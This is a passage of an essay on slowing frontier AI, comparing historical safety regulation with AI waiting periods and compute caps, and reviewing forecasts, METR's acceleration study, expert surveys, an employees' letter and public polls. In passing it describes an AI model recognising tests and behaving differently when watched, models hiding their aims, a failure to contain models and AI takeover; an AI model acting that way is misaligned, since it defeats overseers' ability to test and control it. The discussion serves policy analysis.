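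After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and two more by the end of 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used an algorithm trained on hourly records to predict how much electricity each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from air pollution deaths. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) gives 1,100 extra deaths a year. Even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste storage were far smaller than the cost.

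These deaths are hard to see in the raw statistics. German coal power stayed roughly constant from 2010 to 2017, while renewable capacity more than doubled. Jarvis and colleagues claim that coal use would have fallen if the reactors had kept running. That is plausible, but it depends on their prediction and on the assumption that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power anyway. In the published version, they give a lower range of €3–8 billion a year. They still conclude that the policy makes sense only to someone who greatly overestimates the danger of a nuclear accident.

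Japan also closed its reactors after Fukushima. Electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, compares these deaths with those from the accident, for which it uses a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. Its results, extended to the whole country, indicate that higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. The government could have prevented some of those deaths by helping poorer households pay for heating, so the closures were not the only cause.

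In both countries, people feared a visible, named danger, while the deaths from the alternative were hard to notice among thousands of ordinary deaths from heart and lung disease. This is a serious warning about broad restrictions, but nuclear power had decades of operating records and a known substitute, which made it possible to compare the two risks.

### Deadlines that led to new research

The car standards mostly spread equipment that manufacturers already knew how to make. The American Clean Air Act of 1970, however, required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, which they could not yet do. The carmakers protested that this was impossible.

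Eugene Houdry had already patented a catalytic converter, a device that turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones, in the 1950s. But lead in petrol ruined the converter, and carmakers had little reason to solve the problem because customers breathe little of their own exhaust. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete on pollution control. The companies settled the case without admitting it.

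Once they had a deadline, carmakers and their suppliers developed converters that could survive years of driving, and the government required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year. But the government delayed the full limits several times, and carmakers met them only around 1980. The deadline was too ambitious, but within ten years it led to emissions technology that the market had not produced in the previous twenty.

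In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Clean Air Act had prevented about 205,000 early deaths in 1990. It modelled how much pollution there would have been if controls had stayed at their 1970 level. The estimate covers factories and power stations as well as cars, so it doesn't show how many lives catalytic converters saved. It probably also exaggerates the federal law's effect, because California and other states would have tightened their own rules without it.

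The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, had a similar effect. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, began looking for substitutes but mostly stopped around 1981, when the threat of regulation faded. It resumed in 1986, after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and governments began negotiating. The treaty first required countries to halve their use of CFCs. As substitutes appeared, governments agreed to a full ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

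The EPA projects that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of those deaths would have occurred in the future, so the estimate depends on a model of what would have happened to the ozone layer without the treaty. The effect on research is harder to dispute, since DuPont stopped and restarted its programme as the prospect of regulation changed. Some companies were glad to replace a cheap product with a more profitable one, which made agreement easier. Many of the new chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, so some of the harm shifted from the ozone layer to the climate. Governments agreed to cut those chemicals too in 2016.

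### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, but they feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976.

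Scientists used those seven months to design precautions, such as working with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss's team in Alabama then created such a strain. Scientists learned little during the pause about whether the experiments were dangerous, and the best evidence came after work resumed. In 1979, for example, researchers working in a high-security laboratory found that DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus was on its own. The government gradually relaxed its guidelines as such results came in.

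Safeguards against a danger that nobody could yet estimate were worth a delay of a few months, and they let scientists find out that the danger was small. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium a mistake because the danger turned out to be imaginary, but that judges the decision by what people learned afterwards.

The second pause was longer and less conclusive. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. Supporters of this work, often called gain-of-function research, say it helps predict pandemics, but critics fear it could start one. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later allowed ten of them to continue.

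The government used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose report of about 1,000 pages helped identify the most worrying experiments. But too little was known about how often people make mistakes in laboratories to predict how often a virus would escape. Researchers could have studied these mistakes during the pause without handling dangerous viruses, but nobody had funded a large enough programme.

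The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The review panel considered only a handful of projects in its first five years, and critics complained that the definition of risky research was vague. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause. The first had lasted three years without settling the dispute, and nobody knows whether it prevented an accident. It applied only to federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

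Both pauses mainly produced rules. Asilomar worked better partly because the scientists had a short list of practical questions and few companies yet had money at stake. Genentech, the first big company to use the new methods, was founded in 1976. A pause in AI would affect companies whose income already depends on rapid progress.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The case for making everyone use known fixes applies well to AI, because some developers lag far behind others in preventing cheating and jailbreaks. Fixes can also reach users faster in AI than in cars. In 2012 only about a fifth of the vehicles on American roads had stability control, because old cars last for years, whereas a developer can update a model on its own servers for every user in a day. But a fix for one AI model may fail in its successor, while a seat belt design keeps working from one year's car to the next.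 An AI standard would therefore have to set a required result and require each new model to be tested against it.

Deadlines for new fixes are harder to transfer to AI, because they require a measurable target. An inspector can measure the carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust. For AI, a government could set a deadline for making jailbreaks ten times as expensive, or for halving the rate of false answers at a given level of usefulness, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model is hiding its aims.

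Even a good measure can fail if the product behaves differently during the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the problem by testing cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, regulators would need evidence from real use as well as from official tests.

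A small number of companies develop frontier AI, just as a few large companies made most CFCs. Having so few CFC producers helped governments negotiate a treaty, which also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to switch. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was emitting a banned CFC, and other scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Limits on AI would be harder to enforce, because air samples can't reveal a secret training run and copying a model is much easier than building a chemical plant.

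The slowness of regulation is a greater obstacle. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and the first state law requiring drivers to wear seat belts came 16 years after the federal government required cars to have them. An AI rule that took that long would apply to models dozens of generations later than those it was written for. Regulators can move faster with more staff, as the FDA did after 1992, but a model could still be replaced before a long trial of it ended.

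The comparison with drugs is less exact because AI has many uses. The FDA assesses whether a drug works for a particular disease, which a trial can test. A frontier model may write software, advise patients and help run a laboratory, so no single trial can establish that its benefits exceed its risks. This favours rules for particular uses where the harm is known, such as medical advice, and separate rules for dangers that come from the model itself, such as its ability to break into computers.

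Because AI has so many uses, it is also hard to predict where a broad slowdown would move the harm. When Germany closed its reactors, researchers could work out which power stations would replace them. But if a government held back new AI models, some people would use older ones, which may be less safe, some would switch to open-weight or foreign models, and others would do the work themselves or go without. A slowdown that applied to every developer would reduce this switching, but people would still wait longer for better medicines, as they did after 1962.

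Most of these rules also came after people had seen the harm. Tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads each year before the first federal car standards, and thalidomide had already injured thousands of babies. Society could study these disasters and respond. The people who most want to slow AI fear a catastrophe that would make this impossible, and data on road deaths or drug approvals can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent, because scientists paused their research before anyone was hurt. They could restart it with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and learn from small experiments. AI developers can do something similar only if they can contain the models they are studying, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

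## Forecasts and surveys on slowing down

AI developers have never worked under a compulsory waiting period or a cap on research, so there are no historical data on how much such a measure would delay AI. Forecasters estimate the delay with simulations, which depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development. Whether the delay would be worthwhile is mostly a matter of expert opinion, and survey results vary greatly with the wording of the question.

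### How much time each measure would buy

Most published estimates come from one simulation, built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In outline, it works like this:

1. A company has human researchers, AI models that help them, and computing power for experiments. Together these determine how fast its algorithms improve.
2. Better algorithms and more computing power for training produce more capable models.
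3. More capable models do more of the coding and get better at judging which experiments are worth running. The algorithms then improve faster, and the loop repeats.

Nobody knows how strong each of these links is, so the modellers run the simulation with many different values and report the median result. To estimate a rule's effect, they compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without the rule. One milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

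Some of the measures are already in use. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland estimated the effect of both steps, and of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants a law to require. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same simulation to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's computing power.

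| Measure | Delay | Milestone delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Superhuman AI researcher |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | Superhuman AI researcher |
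| 60–90 day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year | Very rapid, AI-driven progress |

The six-week training delay gains so little because the company continues its research in the meantime and has better algorithms when the run starts. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates this delay.

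A 60-day wait before researchers can use each new model gains more than 60 days because the delays accumulate. During the wait, researchers work with a slightly weaker model, so they finish the next one later, and then they have to wait to use that one too. But the wait gains far less time than stopping research for 60 days per model would, because, as Gould and Bostock point out, the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

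A much simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that

pace of progress now = r × capability of the models in use,

where r is a constant, and that capability would grow tenfold in 14 months without a wait. If researchers always have to use models that are 60 days old, the same growth takes about 18 months. The four-month gain hardly changes if AI progresses twice as fast. In this version a waiting period buys a roughly fixed number of months, which depends mainly on the length of the wait and on how much progress remains before the danger.

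Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. Häggström (2026) makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped for 14 days for each generation, the waits would add only 12 weeks.

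The delay also depends on what companies may do while they wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by an AI company employee writing as annawang (2026), proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, they could then use that version only for safety testing. They could keep training the model during that time. Blocking training as well would lengthen the delay, but developers might then test fewer versions, and they would have untried improvements ready to use when training resumed. A wait can be useful even if it delays AI very little, because it guarantees that somebody tests a model before the company relies on it.

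A cap on computing power gains more because it restricts research directly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt to describe how research inputs combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Larsen and Dean illustrate their plan with an imaginary company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. A 15% cap would leave that research with less than a quarter of its former computing power. By the formula, progress would fall to about half its old speed if the cut affected only experiments, and to about a quarter if AI systems did all the work and lost computing power in the same proportion. Larsen and Dean call their estimate of a year rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would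 use it to set up a more durable policy.

Two of the modellers, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), find in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps on R&D compute are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

The modellers also campaign for companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Their estimate that Amodei's measures gain only weeks or months helps their case for stronger measures. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and they publish the simulation so that others can try different settings. But Gould and Bostock used the same simulation, so their estimate of 126 days checks the arithmetic but not the assumptions.

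### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Of those assumptions, the ones about recursive self-improvement matter most. If AI contributed nothing to research, barring new models from research would cause no delay. As AI does more of the research, a waiting period slows progress more, and the danger arrives sooner if there is no waiting period.

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, which studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found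 no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The "twice as fast" estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test results, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check the central claim. Interpreting even the public tests requires inside data, because someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

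If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not work on the study, reasons as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
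2. Algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup needed today is probably higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but this is weak support for the result because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Although today's tools are far better, people are no better at judging how much the tools help them. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because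 of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Tadepalli disputes Cotra's second step. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and the extra experiments also speed up progress. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR is confident that growth in computing power for *training* does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about research as a whole, so both can be true.

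This disagreement matters for the choice of policy. If AI labour causes most of the acceleration, a waiting period would restrict the main cause. If computing power does, companies could keep accelerating with older models and more chips, so a cap would work better. The uncertainty is a good reason to combine the two, as some of the modellers suggest.

METR's estimate also changed the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given even odds of one before 2029. The new date depends on the method:

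- Extrapolating recent trends gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the simulation that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.
- Requiring the runs to match a smaller speedup in May 2026 as well gives a later date.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030, though many people remain sceptical. Many of the forecasters were reacting to the same report, whose main evidence is secret, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

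If the early dates are right, the usual way of funding research is too slow. A grant that takes a year to award and two years to carry out would end in late 2029. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical work on AI safety will not produce results in the next 6 to 12 months, when he believes they are most needed, and would redirect that effort to persuading companies or California to slow AI development. If the dates are ten years too early, the same grant could be among the best uses of the money.

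### Computing power for safety research

Extra months are useful only if safety researchers have the resources to use them. AI companies don't publish what share of their computing power goes to safety, so outsiders don't know. OpenAI, for example, promised a fifth of its computing power to safety, and outsiders learned only from people who spoke to the press that the safety team had received far less.

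In Larsen and Dean's example, an imaginary company spends 4% of its computing power on research that doesn't advance capabilities and 16 times as much on research that does. Their proposed reallocation would change those shares to 11% and 19%, respectively, and raise the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. These figures illustrate the plan and were not measured at any company.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes replacing guesses with data by having each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. The paper argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such a system. Without it, a company could obey a waiting period on the chips that inspectors watch and break it on the others.

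Sorting the jobs into safety and capabilities research would be hard. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This stops companies from relabelling ordinary product work as safety, but it could also count some of the most successful safety research as capabilities research. Teaching a coding agent not to cheat makes it a better product, so a strict cap might force a company to choose between that work and training its next model. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has also proposed a minimum share for safety research, which would reduce the problem.

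Companies could also take the computing power from customers, as in Gan's model. If development at full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe, doing this early lowers that chance to 14%, provided that safety researchers can turn more computing power into safety at a steady rate.

### How well AI does alignment research

AI systems could make each extra month more productive. The best evidence so far comes from two Anthropic studies. In one, which covered ten failures, Claude did better than experienced researchers who had much less time. The other tested a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Both measured only failures that a test can score.

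If capabilities advance twice as fast as before, alignment research has to speed up by as much to keep pace. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would then have to make safety researchers about 3.5 times as productive if they get no extra computing power, but only twice as productive if their computing power doubles. Nobody has tested whether the formula fits alignment research. If it does, a safety team with excellent AI tools could still fall behind for lack of chips.

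METR's study has no equivalent for safety research. Mowshowitz quotes one observer who used to think slowing down was pointless. He was shocked by how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thinks another six months might decide the outcome. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that is worse at safety research than at capabilities research would widen the gap between the two even if every team had equal access to it.

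A waiting period could instead favor safety research. Anthropic's 14-day rule stops the company from using a new model for capabilities research but not for alignment research, so its safety researchers have a better model than their colleagues for two weeks. A 90-day wait on the same terms would extend this short head start. Annawang's version would not give them this advantage, because it allows only safety testing during the wait.

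### What AI researchers and other experts think

The largest survey of AI researchers found much more agreement on prioritizing safety research than on how fast AI should progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

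These answers resemble the research-first position, but they don't show what respondents thought of a law in one country, because on the question about speed they were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. The survey also dates from late 2023, when AI did little of the work of building AI, so a "slower" rate would mean something quite different now.

The same survey shows how strongly wording can affect experts' forecasts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. With a gap that large, the respondents probably don't have settled forecasts.

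Only about 15% of the people invited took part. If 70% of those who answered wanted more priority for safety, but only half of the others would have, the figure for everyone invited would be 53%. The two groups may not have differed in this way, since people also skip surveys because they are busy. The survey is good evidence that support for safety research was common in 2023, but weaker evidence of the exact percentage.

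Experts' views on stopping AI depend on the condition attached:

- In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, which *Coordinated Pausing* cites, 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.
- In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70% opposed halting research on human-level AI until full safety and control mechanisms exist.

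The results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. Experts can easily agree to a pause if the condition is "sufficiently dangerous", since each can imagine a danger that would justify one. "Full safety" is a standard that developers might never meet, which is also Decker's objection to a pause until alignment is solved. Neither question describes a moderate measure such as a 90-day wait. The 2023 survey drew on people who already worked on the risks of advanced AI, while the other drew mostly on academics.

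Survey questions about particular safeguards are more useful to a legislator. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, and biological and nuclear risks to rate 27 measures. They rated three highest: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. In each of four areas of risk, more than 60% of the experts agreed that these three would work.

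All three measures would regulate AI without necessarily slowing it much. The experts' support is a reason to try them, but it can't show how much harm they would prevent. When the experts were surveyed, no frontier model had undergone a compulsory audit. They were also rating the measures as they should work, and California's experience with incident reports shows that a real law can fall far short of that.

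### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

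The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026) says so in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signatories and said they did not want a pause. Other reports missed this, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which described the letter as urging the government to slow AI development.

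The letter's careful wording allowed people with very different views to sign it. The signers included Amodei and Pachocki, who later called for a slowdown; Barak, who thinks a pause is infeasible; and Leike, who takes no position on AI laws in his essay. In personal comments, one OpenAI employee wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down, while another said he was not in favour of stopping. The letter is therefore strong evidence that many insiders want the option to slow AI, but we can infer little from it about how many would use that option today.

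Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. Soares objects that the letter was too soft. He points out that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of human control, and that readers may assume the first when some signatories mean the second.

More than 1,200 people signed within about a day. A count that Mowshowitz quotes, with staff totals from LinkedIn, gives these shares on the evening of publication:

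| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

About 96% of the staff of these companies had not signed. Some had probably not seen the letter, some may have feared for their careers, and some disagreed, but the count doesn't show how many fall into each group. The totals also include salespeople and lawyers, while the signatories include many of the most senior researchers. Anthropic's share may be high because its staff are more concerned, or simply because its chief executive signed. Employees' financial interest could also discourage them from supporting limits on their industry, or encourage them to support limits that protect their company's lead.

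Both sides of the dispute could support the letter's request for tools to check how much computing power a company uses, or whether it has kept to a waiting period. These tools require research before anyone can build them, and funding that research does not slow AI development until a government or company decides to use the tools. Without it, a government that later wants to slow AI may have only crude methods available.

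### What the public thinks

Polls of Americans consistently find more support for caution than for speed, but the size of the majority depends on the options people are given. Gallup ran one such poll in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in AI. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling group, ran another in 2024. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about a pause in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, asked about superhuman AI in 2025.

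| Pollster | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Pew | Worry more that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Rethink Priorities | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research, with a neutral option | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
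| Future of Life Institute | Several views on developing superhuman AI | 64% against it until it is proven safe, or ever |

Gallup's question comes closest to asking about a slowdown, and its result is striking for a poll backed by a group that worries about losing to China. But the question sets safety and data security against speed, without mentioning that a slowdown might delay new medicines or help a foreign rival. Support would probably be much lower in a poll that mentioned only those drawbacks.

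Offering a middle answer also changes the result. The polling company YouGov asked about a pause in several ways at around the same time as Rethink Priorities and found 58–61% in favour. One-fifth of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose the neutral option, and some of them would probably have supported a pause if that option had not been available. A majority that includes people with no strong view can disappear once a real law has drawbacks and opponents.

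The public may care less about the exact policy than about whether anyone is in charge. Pew asked more than 1,000 AI experts the same question about regulation, and 56% worried that the government would not do enough, nearly the same share as the public. People who gave that answer could support audits, liability, a waiting period or a ban. Their answer also doesn't show whether they want the government to spend more on safety research, because none of the four questions asked people to choose between funding research and slowing AI down.
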